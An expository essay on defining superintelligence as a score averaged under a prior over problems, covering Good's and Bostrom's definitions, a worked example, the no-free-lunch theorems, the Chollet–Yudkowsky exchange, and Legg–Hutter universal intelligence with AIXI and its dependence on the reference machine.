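# Defining superintelligence by a prior over problems, and how that prior changes for a superintelligence

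## What the definition says

A superintelligence is a hypothetical agent, usually a machine, that is far more intelligent than humans. Most philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies who use the word describe it as outperforming people at nearly everything. "Nearly everything" is hard to define because there are infinitely many possible problems, and a pocket calculator already outperforms every living person at some of them. So anyone who calls one agent smarter than another has chosen, often without noticing, which problems count and how much.

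One way to make that choice explicit is to write it as a probability distribution over problems. A system is then superintelligent if, on average under that distribution, it does much better than humans. This form of the definition has no single author and draws on both formal work on measuring machine intelligence and several decades of looser verbal definitions. Problems with the verbal definitions are the reason to use a formal one.

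### "All" and "of interest"

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Read strictly, this definition excludes a machine that far surpassed every physicist and novelist but lost to one gifted negotiator.

Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends on the word "all" in his definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual activities also surpasses them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. If the definition did not require all intellectual activities, a machine could meet it and still be bad at designing machines.

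*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), which did much to popularise the term, suggests that Good may have been the first to set out the essentials of this scenario. Bostrom's own definition is softer. He tentatively defines a superintelligence as a mind whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest", in a passage that *AI as IA* (2025) reproduces. The definition depends on performance, and Bostrom adds that it is noncommittal about how the system works and whether it has conscious experience.

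"Virtually all" allows a few weak areas but doesn't specify how many. "Of interest" limits which domains count but doesn't specify whose interest matters. Bostrom's wording has also varied. The 1997 version, preserved in a wiki entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, has "practically every field". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short answer to a magazine-style question that shares its title with the later book, has "every significant cognitive domain". In a lecture on the dangers of AI, Wilks (2019) cites another formulation, in which the superior minds need only be ahead across "many" domains, and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. A system that trails people in one field out of ten passes the test of "many", probably passes "practically every", and passes "every significant" only if someone judges that one field insignificant.

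Formal papers loosen the definition in the same way. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024), a paper on what anyone could prove about such machines, follows Good in defining an intelligent machine, but requires only that it be on a par with humans in "many, if not all" intellectual activities. This weaker requirement is enough for Fox's theorems but would not be enough for Good's intelligence explosion.

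Counting the domains in which a system outperforms humans is already a way of weighting them. Each domain gets an equal share, so whoever draws the boundaries decides how much weight each part of life receives. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) has a chart that more or less makes such a count. It compares a hypothetical superintelligence with a human on 20 domains, and the machine is ahead on all but three. The chart also shows a "savant", a system ahead on only two. The count distinguishes these extremes clearly enough, but it depends on how the domains are divided. If one of the superintelligence's three weak domains were split into ten finer ones, a machine with the same abilities would trail on 12 of 29 domains.

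Taking "all" literally does not help either. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) considers average performance across all possible problems and concludes that AI was already smarter than any human, a result it admits is somewhat controversial. But if all possible learning tasks are weighted equally, every learning algorithm does equally well, according to AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems*. On everyday human tasks alone, people in 2020 would have comfortably outperformed any machine. These answers conflict even without any disagreement about what machines could do in 2020.

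*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), asks of superintelligence "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?", but leaves detailed discussion of these questions out of scope. Its working definition requires superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. This rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which are superhuman only at Go and at predicting protein structures, respectively. The definition is probably precise enough for a survey of possible routes to superintelligence, but it doesn't settle whether a system qualifies if it is far ahead of humans on some things people care about and behind on others.

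### Problems, weights and scores

The repair is to replace the vague quantifier with numbers. A few terms are needed.

A *problem* is a situation together with a measure of how well an agent does in it. For example, "win this game of chess from the opening position against this opponent, in under an hour" is a problem, but "chess" alone is not. The *problem space* is the set of all problems under consideration. A *prior over problems* is a probability distribution on that space. It gives each problem x a weight P(x) of zero or more, and the weights sum to 1. A problem's weight determines how much it counts in the comparison.

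Let success(A, x) be how well agent A can expect to do on problem x, on a scale from 0 (certain failure) to 1 (certain success). The *score* of A under the prior P is the weighted average:

score(A, P) = Σₓ P(x) · success(A, x)

The *advantage* of a system is its score minus the human score under the same prior:

advantage(A, P) = score(A, P) − score(human, P) = Σₓ P(x) · [success(A, x) − success(human, x)]

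A system is superintelligent relative to P if its advantage is large. Anyone using this definition must also choose how large the advantage has to be and which humans to compare the system with. Two people can agree on every success rate and still disagree about whether a system is superintelligent, because they may use different priors P. Testing the system can help settle a disagreement about success(A, x), but not one about P, where they have to argue about how much each problem ought to count.

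The formula follows a pattern that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter introduced. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* starts from the informal idea of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turns it into an average that gives simpler environments more weight. In a footnote to their 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called for something similar. They wanted to measure how well an agent achieves its goals across a "canonical distribution of environments", and to penalise agents that use more resources. The score above leaves out the penalty. The hard part is finding a canonical distribution, meaning one that everyone has reason to accept.

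One candidate comes from Genewein and colleagues, who remark that readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad could limit it to tasks of current and future human interest, either with a hard boundary or in a "soft probabilistic fashion". A hard boundary gives zero weight to everything outside the set but leaves open how to weight the tasks inside it. The soft version is a prior over problems in the sense used here. It gives a lot of weight to tasks people face daily and a little to tasks they hardly ever face.

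### The evaluator's weights and the agent's beliefs

"Prior" has an older and more common meaning that is easily confused with this one. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing the evidence. An anecdote in Gizmodo about Good, a Bayesian who disbelieved in God, shows how this works. If he had been 100 percent certain that God did not exist, no evidence could have changed his mind, not even God's appearance. To stay consistent, he therefore gave God's existence a small positive probability.

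An agent reasons from its *belief prior* and revises it as evidence arrives. The prior over problems belongs instead to whoever is evaluating the agent, and the agent doesn't need to know about it. An agent whose belief prior gives a true hypothesis zero probability can never learn that it was wrong, whereas an evaluator who gives a problem zero weight has only decided to ignore how agents do on it.

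A system's beliefs still affect its score, but only through its success rates. For example, a system that starts out nearly certain that strangers tell the truth will misjudge many people, so it will succeed less often on problems of social judgement. The weight that the evaluator puts on those problems does not change.

The Legg and Hutter measure is a natural source of the confusion. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes it as "likelihood-weighted expected performance", with simpler environments treated as more likely, and rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify that weighting. The objection is fair if the weights are a prediction about which environments a decision maker will probably face, because the prediction might be wrong. An evaluator can avoid the objection by presenting the weights as a choice about how much each environment should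 count. But that choice also needs reasons, and giving simple problems more weight is not obviously easier to defend as a choice than as a prediction.

### A worked example

Suppose the problem space has four classes of problem: everyday planning, such as getting a family through a week of work, school and meals; social judgement, such as working out whether a colleague is angry or only tired; technical research, which means finding out how to do things nobody can do yet; and contests with rivals as able as the system itself. The numbers below are invented and are not estimates of any real system. The weights stand in for a *human prior*, a prior over problems estimated from the problems humans meet or care about.

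| Class of problem | Weight | Human success | System success | Contribution to advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday planning | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.0250 |
| Social judgement | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.0175 |
| Technical research | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.80 | +0.0700 |
| Contests with equally able rivals | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.0010 |

Multiplying each success rate by its weight and adding up gives the scores:

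human score = 0.450 + 0.280 + 0.042 + 0.002 = 0.774

system score = 0.475 + 0.2975 + 0.112 + 0.001 = 0.8855

The advantage is 0.8855 − 0.774 = 0.1115. In a random sample of a thousand problems from the human prior, the system would solve about 886 on average and the human 774.

The table has a row for contests so that the system does worse than humans at something. Humans could do better there because rivals put all their effort into beating the system and leave people alone, but the arithmetic does not depend on this explanation. The contests have a weight of 0.01, so although the system succeeds half as often as a person does, this takes just one thousandth off its score.

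Most of the advantage comes from the research row, which has a weight of only 0.14 but contributes 0.0700 of the 0.1115, or about 63 percent. The system is only slightly ahead in planning and social judgement, partly because people already succeed so often that there is little room to do better.

This system does not meet Good's definition, because it loses at contests. Bostrom's is harder to apply. The system is ahead on classes that carry 99 percent of the weight, which seems to satisfy "virtually all", but it is doubtful that 0.95 "greatly exceeds" the human 0.90. With an average, a huge lead on one class of problems can make up for small leads or losses on others, which neither definition allows.

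That flexibility has a drawback. Bostrom argues in the 2009 piece that superintelligence would be the last invention people need to make, because "by definition" it would be much better at inventing than they are. This no longer follows if superintelligence is defined by an average. If the system's success at research drops from 0.80 to the human 0.30 and the other rows stay the same, its score falls to 0.8155, which is still 0.0415 above the human score even though it is no better than people at research. An argument from superintelligence to an intelligence explosion therefore has to show that the system is good at designing AI in particular. That requirement seems right, because the system's ability to design AI was always a factual claim.

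*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, raises a related objection. It argues that Bostrom switches between three ideas of intelligence: the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks humans do, a single measurable quantity, and skill at prediction and planning. If intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, the essay argues, there may be no one variable that a machine could keep increasing in itself. The score also reduces a bundle of abilities to one number, but it only summarizes the rows, as a grade average summarizes a student's grades, and the formula doesn't imply that they have a common cause. A commenter on the essay replied that a machine could improve itself on several variables at once. That is possible and would raise the score, but the evidence for it would have to come from the separate rows.

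The weights in the table come from human lives, which are spent mostly on planning and getting along with people and hardly ever involve a contest with a superhuman rival. A superintelligence would not lead a human life, so the 0.1115 measures how well it would do on our problems and may be a poor guide to how well it would do on the problems it would face.

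## Why no agent is best on all possible problems

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, under fairly broad conditions, all agents have the same average score when every possible problem counts equally. They also show that no agent does at least as well as every other agent on every problem and better on some. Such an agent would rank first whatever weights the problems were given. Under these conditions, even an evaluator who distrusts weights drawn from human lives has to give some problems more weight than others to rank agents.

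### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known of these results in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They define a search problem as a function f that gives each point in a set X a value from a set Y. The searcher doesn't know f. It picks points one at a time, learns the value at each, and tries to reach a good value in as few picks, or probes, as possible. In planning a delivery round, for example, the points are the possible routes and the values are their lengths.

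A search method is a rule that takes the points and values seen so far and returns the next point to probe. Wolpert and Macready assume that X and Y are finite and that the method never returns to a point it has already probed. Then, for any two methods a and b, any number of probes m and any sequence of values d,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b)

where P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a sees exactly the values d in its first m probes of f. The sum runs over every function from X to Y and counts each of them once. Since the two sums match for every sequence, any measure of success that depends only on the values seen has the same average for a as for b.

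The theorem covers even very bad methods. Wolpert and Macready point out that, contrary to what one would expect, walking uphill is no better than walking downhill for finding the highest point in a landscape, when averaged over all possible landscapes. Picking points at random does as well as either. The theorem leaves out computing time, so one method can still take less time to run than another.

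### Three boxes

A small example shows why this happens. Three closed boxes, A, B and C, each hold a 0 or a 1, so there are eight possible fillings. The aim is to find a 1. For each filling, the table gives the probe at which each of two search orders finds its first 1.

| Filling of A, B, C | Order A, B, C | Order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | never | never |
| 001 | 3 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 2 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
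| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

A searcher who starts with A finds a 1 at the first probe in 4 of the 8 fillings, at the second in 2, at the third in 1, and never in 1. All six search orders give these same counts, though not always on the same fillings.

Letting the contents of the first box decide which box to open next doesn't improve a searcher's average. If a method saw the same three values in the same order on two fillings, it would have opened the same boxes in the same order both times, so the fillings would be identical. Different fillings therefore produce different sequences. There are eight fillings and eight possible sequences, so every method produces each sequence exactly once. Methods differ only in which filling produces which sequence, and this doesn't affect an average that gives every filling equal weight.

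For the same reason, no method is best overall. The order A, B, C beats C, B, A on the fillings 100 and 110, loses on 001 and 011, and ties on the other four. If one method were never slower than another and sometimes faster, it would have better counts, but every method has the same counts of 4, 2, 1 and 1.

This result depends on the ban on repeated probes. A forgetful searcher who opens A twice, then B and C, finds the first 1 at probe one in 4 fillings, at probe three in 2 and at probe four in 1. This is never faster than A, B, C and sometimes slower. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) proves the general version by treating a repeat visit as a visit to an extra point that must hold the same value as the original. That constraint breaks the symmetry the theorem relies on. Wolpert and Macready avoid this problem by counting only distinct probes, so their theorem still allows some agents to do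 worse than others by wasting probes on repeats.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) reports that a no-free-lunch theorem typically does not hold when the points being searched form a continuum, and credits this finding to Auger and Teytaud. Wolpert and Macready defend assuming finiteness on the grounds that a digital computer only handles finitely many points and values. That seems fair for search software, but it helps less with "all possible problems", which form an infinite set. The evaluator who wanted to count every problem equally may be unable to, because an infinite list of problems has no equal weighting. If each problem has the same positive weight, the total is infinite, and if each has zero weight, the total is zero. Streeter (2003) makes this point about infinite sets of functions in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a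 No Free Lunch Result Does Not Hold*.

### What uneven weights change

Now give the filling 100 a weight of 0.30 and each of the other seven fillings a weight of 0.10. Adding up the weights for each outcome gives:

| First 1 found at | Equal weights, any order | Uneven weights, order A, B, C | Uneven weights, order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe one | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probe two | 0.250 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
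| Probe three | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Never | 0.125 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If success means finding a 1 on the first probe, the searcher that uses the order A, B, C now scores 0.60 and the other searcher scores 0.40. The searchers are the same as before, but the first is better suited to a world in which A is the box most likely to hold a 1.

Uneven weights don't always break the tie. If the empty filling 000 has weight 0.70 and each of the three fillings with a single 1 has weight 0.10, every order again has a 0.10 chance of finding the 1 at each probe and a 0.70 chance of never finding one. Streeter proves that, in general, all methods tie exactly when any two functions that are rearrangements of each other have equal weight. The fillings 100 and 001, for example, are rearrangements because they have the same contents in different boxes. The tie therefore breaks only when the weights depend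 on where the 1s are, not just on how many there are.

If the evaluator keeps equal weights but removes some of the problems, the agents still tie only if the remaining set contains every rearrangement of each of its members, according to Igel and Toussaint in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. With three boxes, only 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of fillings meet this condition. Igel and Toussaint add that such sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets, and that the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be among them.

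Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes the performance of a search method as an inner product of two lists, which give how well the method does on each function and how probable that function is. An agent's score under a prior is the same kind of sum. Since the method affects only the first list and the world only the second, a high score always means that the method does well on the functions that are probable. Wolpert's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Thousands of person-years of work have presumably produced methods that suit the tours researchers care about, but nobody should expect those methods to suit an arbitrary list of numbers.

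Similar theorems hold for learning, which is closer than opening boxes to what most people mean by intelligence. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates one with a forecaster who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible forecasting rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, a rule that predicts more of the same is right half the time, and so is a rule that predicts the opposite.

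### Chollet's argument and the reply

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, used the theorem in an essay against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay passage by passage. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI.) Set out in steps, Chollet's argument runs:

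1. No problem-solving method can outperform chance across all possible problems.
2. Intelligence is a problem-solving method.
3. Therefore there is no such thing as general intelligence.

Chollet concludes that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. An octopus is specialized in the problem of being an octopus, and a human in the problem of being human.

The first step is a loose statement of the no-free-lunch theorem, and the second is reasonable. But the conclusion follows only if an intelligence must beat chance on average over all possible problems, weighted equally, to count as general. Chollet doesn't state this premise, and Yudkowsky rejects it. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem and agrees that human intelligence suits a particular class of problems, but he thinks the class is very broad. He calls the real universe "low-entropy", meaning that it is highly ordered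 and its future resembles its past, so how an agent would do in worlds without any order doesn't matter in practice. He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial and thinks that citing it as a limit on AI is "not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky's main example is a coin. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then a thousand heads followed by a tail is as likely as 1,001 heads. A reasoner with this belief prior still expects 50-50 after a thousand heads, and never learns anything. An evaluator who also weights the sequences equally finds that no predictor is right more than half the time on average.

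Three predictors that do better in an ordered world differ in the range of sequences they can predict. The first always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 percent of the time and poor for most others. The second uses Laplace's rule of succession: after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. Given a couple of hundred flips, Laplace's rule does about as well on the 73 percent coin as the fixed 0.73, and it also works on a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. The third is a person, who immediately spots a strict alternation of heads and tails, which Laplace's rule can't detect. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the person as more general than Laplace's rule and Laplace's rule as more general than the fixed 0.73. On a truly random sequence none of them has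 an advantage, and looking for patterns that aren't there makes their predictions only slightly worse.

Chollet's unstated premise would rule out more than generally intelligent machines. An equal average over all possible problems gives people, octopuses and an agent that acts at random the same score. If that tie proved that no machine can be generally intelligent, it would also prove that humans are no smarter than any other animal. Chollet comes close to accepting this when he describes people and octopuses as two kinds of specialist. But people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, which natural selection never prepared them for. Yudkowsky attributes this to deep regularities that the Moon shares with the Earth, which make past experience a guide there too. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an earlier statement of this reply, argues more generally that any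 such proof against machine intelligence would also apply to the human brain, which is a physical system too and evidently works. The page concedes that some results of this broad kind do apply in our universe, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion.

Chollet has a second argument, which does not depend on the theorem. He argues that all the intelligent systems we know are specialized, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs or survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky grants that the part of the brain that controls movement may be this specialized, but he expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. Both are guesses about experiments nobody has run. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum essay, raises a related worry that,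 theorems aside, generalizing intelligence may simply be very hard, since institutions and people with computers are more general than individuals and still have blind spots. Only evidence from the actual world can settle how widely one agent's abilities can extend there.

### Ordered in which way?

Yudkowsky's reply rules out the equal average but doesn't specify which weights to use instead. Even in the box example, knowing that the universe is ordered isn't enough to determine which box to start with. A world with the extra weight on 100 is as ordered as one with it on 001, but the first favours starting with A and the second favours starting with C by the same margin.

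In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) writes that the equal average over problems was only a mathematical tool. He takes the theorems' main message to be that, loosely speaking, there are "as many priors" for which method A does better than method B as there are for the reverse. The two methods therefore tie again when averaged over all priors. Showing only that real problems are unevenly distributed does not yet give a reason to prefer one method to another.

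One of his examples compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. The researcher hides part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation follows the same steps but keeps the method that predicts worst. Suppose the choice is between a method that predicts whichever of 0 and 1 has been more common so far and a method that predicts the less common one. If the answer is always the same, anti-cross-validation picks the second method and is wrong every time. But by the theorem there must be a prior under which it beats coin-tossing. Since the two methods always make opposite predictions, ordinary cross-validation does worse than coin-tossing under that prior.

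Almost everyone believes that the world is not like that. This belief is itself a prior, and Wolpert notes in the 2020 chapter that it is quite hard to express mathematically, even though all of science relies on it.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that saying as many priors favour A as favour B treats all priors alike, which needs a justification just as treating all functions alike did. They put the burden of proof on Wolpert and think he has not met it. They also report a common criticism that averaging equally over functions amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned, however many examples the learner sees. Their objection looks sound, and it weakens the claim that all methods are equally good.

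A prior is still needed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that doesn't involve averaging. For any method that learns from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. They show that this holds in several standard settings, though not in every possible one. The weaker claim is enough for comparing agents, because if each of two agents beats the other on some problems, calling one better overall requires weighing the problems it wins against those it loses.

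Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods can still be justified despite this. They point out that these methods take both data and a model, meaning a set of assumptions about the case at hand. A Bayesian method, for example, can't do anything without a prior. Mathematicians can then prove that the method does well if the model is right, without having to prove that the universe in general is favourable to learning. They can justify cross-validation in this relative way, but not its opposite.

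We can justify calling a system superintelligent in the same way, but relative to a prior over problems instead of a model, and in both cases the justification is only as good as the assumptions.

One candidate for the missing prior gives more weight to problems with shorter descriptions, and Streeter shows that methods do not all tie under such a prior. Suppose 1,000 boxes hold 0 and 1 alternately, and a computer program of 200 bits can describe this filling. Streeter uses a prior developed by Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin, which gives a function with a program of k bits a weight of at least 2⁻ᵏ, so the alternating filling has a weight of at least 2⁻²⁰⁰. For all methods to tie, every rearrangement of the filling would need the same weight. There are about 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to arrange 500 zeros and 500 ones, but at most 2²⁰⁰ fillings can have a weight that large, because the weights sum to no more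 than 1. The rearrangements therefore can't all have the same weight, and some methods must do better than others.

Streeter gets a similar result without favouring short descriptions, by excluding extremely long ones and weighting the rest equally. For a search over all 32-byte strings, where each string has a one-byte value, the tie fails for any reasonable limit on description length below about 9 × 10⁷⁷ bits. The universe has an estimated 10⁸⁰ atoms, so every function that anyone could store on a computer falls well within that limit.

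Streeter acknowledges that these proofs guarantee only that some method beats another by some measure of success. The better method might still be no better than random search, and the measure might be one that nobody cares about. Another attempt to refute the theorems uses the mathematics of description length, and Wolpert replies that it simply assumes a particular prior. Streeter's weighting also assumes one, and it breaks the tie only because that prior favours short descriptions.

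## Weighting problems by simplicity

A prior that favours problems with short descriptions appeals to people who distrust weights based on human life, because the length of a description doesn't depend on who cares about the problem. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) built a complete measure of intelligence on this idea. They wanted a single scale for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, and they call the result "in no way anthropocentric".

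### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the string. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a trillion, since a program usually has to store the whole list to reproduce it. No general procedure can calculate K. Finding a short program proves that K is no higher than that program's length, but a shorter program may still exist.

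Legg and Hutter apply K to *environments*, which serve as the problems. An environment interacts with an agent in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In one example, two coins are tossed and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if it is correct. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, but if the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

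Legg and Hutter measure an agent's success in an environment by its expected total reward. They require that the rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1, so the expected total lies between 0 and 1, like success(A, x). They include every environment that a computer could simulate, even ones with random events. According to *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, nobody has shown that any physical system lies outside this set.

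The *universal intelligence* of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where μ runs over all these environments and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. This is the score formula again, with 2^(−K) as the weight. (The weights may add up to less than 1, but dividing each of them by the total would fix this without changing any ranking.) Every extra bit halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much.

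Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, and Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor well is part of being intelligent. An agent that expects simple patterns ought to score well, and it will if simple environments carry most of the weight.

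How simple an environment is doesn't determine how easy it is. An environment can have a high K and still give full reward whatever the agent does, so no agent can fail in it.

Legg and Hutter can't calculate any scores, but they argue for some rankings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after which observations ranks higher. An agent that also plans one step further ahead ranks higher still. It can learn to climb a playground slide, even though climbing brings no reward at first, to get a bigger reward on the way down, while the crude learner mostly stays at the bottom and collects a small reward for resting.

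### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment a probability of 2^(−K) and revises these probabilities by Bayes's rule after each observation. Before each action, it considers every possible future under every environment that still fits the evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI, because K is uncomputable, and the planning would take far too long even if K were computable.

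AIXI's starting probabilities are a belief prior and the weights in Υ are a prior over problems, but both are the same distribution, 2^(−K). AIXI scores highest because it maximises its expected reward under this distribution, and Υ then averages its rewards under the same one. The match is deliberate, since Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had constructed to fit AIXI. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the weights are good.

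AIXI doesn't do best in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". Answering yes wins the note every time until the thirteenth round, when answering yes gets the player shot. A sensible player learns the pattern and dies, while a player not intelligent enough to notice it may say no and live. Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible player more intelligent. Their weighting tends to favor that player too, because a game with a special rule for round thirteen takes more bits to describe than the same game without it, and so gets less weight.

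Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter themselves, use the measure in their report but say that this use is "not literal". They use it to describe a continuum, with human-level systems some way along it, superintelligence further up and AIXI at the end, so they don't have to name an exact score at which superintelligence begins. Limiting its use in this way seems sensible, since nobody can compute the measure.

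### Which computer runs the program?

The length of a program depends on the computer or language it is written for, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program, to define K. Switching to another reference machine raises K by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets the new machine simulate the old one. This limit is the same for every string.

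The weights are powers of two, so a change of 20 bits, about two and a half characters of ordinary text, multiplies or divides a weight by 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how much freedom this leaves. He takes an ordinary reference machine and any environment, and designs a new machine that runs that environment when its program is the single bit 1. The new machine can also run all the old programs, but only with a row of zeros in front of them, so it still qualifies as a reference machine. With 20 zeros, the chosen environment has a weight of one half and all the others together have less than one millionth. If the chosen environment is chess against a strong opponent, Deep Blue now ranks far above the crude learner with its table.

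Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, went further and called Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective". They construct a *dogmatic prior* for any routine a computer could follow, such as always pressing the same button. This prior gives a high probability to a world that looks exactly like the normal one while the agent follows the routine, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. An AIXI with this prior follows the routine unless the future reward it expects from doing so is close to zero. It never learns that departing is safe, because everything it sees while following the routine is equally likely in the normal world and in the one where departing ends all reward.

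Leike and Hutter can make AIXI score close to the minimum on the ordinary measure by giving it a dogmatic prior that keeps it following a bad enough routine. If the evaluator weights problems by that prior instead, the same routine scores close to the maximum. Any computable routine can be made to score close to the maximum this way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, from taking any action.

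Rigging the measure against AIXI is even easier. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* describes an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to no reward ever, and any other first action leads to full reward forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001. Every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999, even if it acts at random from then on.

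Leike and Hutter prove that over the set of all computable environments, no agent dominates another by doing at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. In their terms, every policy is Pareto optimal. An evaluator therefore can't use dominance to avoid choosing weights. Intuitively, wherever two agents would act differently, some environment gives full reward for the first agent's choice and nothing for the second's. The forgetful searcher who kept reopening box A did worse than other searchers only because the boxes kept their contents, and the full set also contains environments that reward opening the same box twice.

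These machines and priors may all be contrived, and nobody would pick Hibbard's machine by accident. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents, and suggest allowing only simple machines. They expect the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and report that their rankings of simple agents were not very sensitive to it. But excluding contrived machines in a principled way requires a definition of "natural", and Leike and Hutter report that attempts to find one have so far failed.

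Another reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally, and that Thompson sampling eases the problem. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one, so it eventually tests even its firmly held beliefs. This helps with the agent's belief prior but does not improve the evaluator's weights.

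For lopsided comparisons, such as a general learner against a chess computer, any ordinary programming language would probably give the same ranking. But when a person and a machine have different strengths, the choice of language could well decide which ranks higher.

### Are simple environments more likely?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski object to Occam's razor itself. They argue that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret very differently, and they suspect that superintelligent machines might disagree about it too. They grant that simplicity can matter when comparing how much computation different algorithms need, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. In their view, scientists find both simplicity and complexity. For example,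 particles combine into molecules, planets and galaxies, and humans combine into families, firms and nations.

K partly answers the complaint that simplicity is vague. It is precise for a given reference machine, so the remaining disagreement is about which machine to use. Galaxies are weaker evidence than they seem, because something with many parts can have a short description, as a string of a trillion zeros does. A few physical laws and a simple starting state might be enough to generate a galaxy. Whether our own universe has a description that short is an open question.

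Legg and Hutter also argue, without relying on Occam's razor, that the environments in an infinite set can't all have equal weights. Hibbard adds that the weights must approach zero as complexity grows, since only finitely many environments can have a weight above any given positive amount. Every prior over all computable environments therefore gives very little weight to extremely complex ones, whether or not the evaluator believes they are rare.

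This argument doesn't justify halving the weight with each additional bit, though. It is equally consistent with a prior that gives most of its weight to environments of around 5,000 bits and tapers off on both sides. Dominitz and Manski's objection therefore still applies to the specific choice of 2^(−K).

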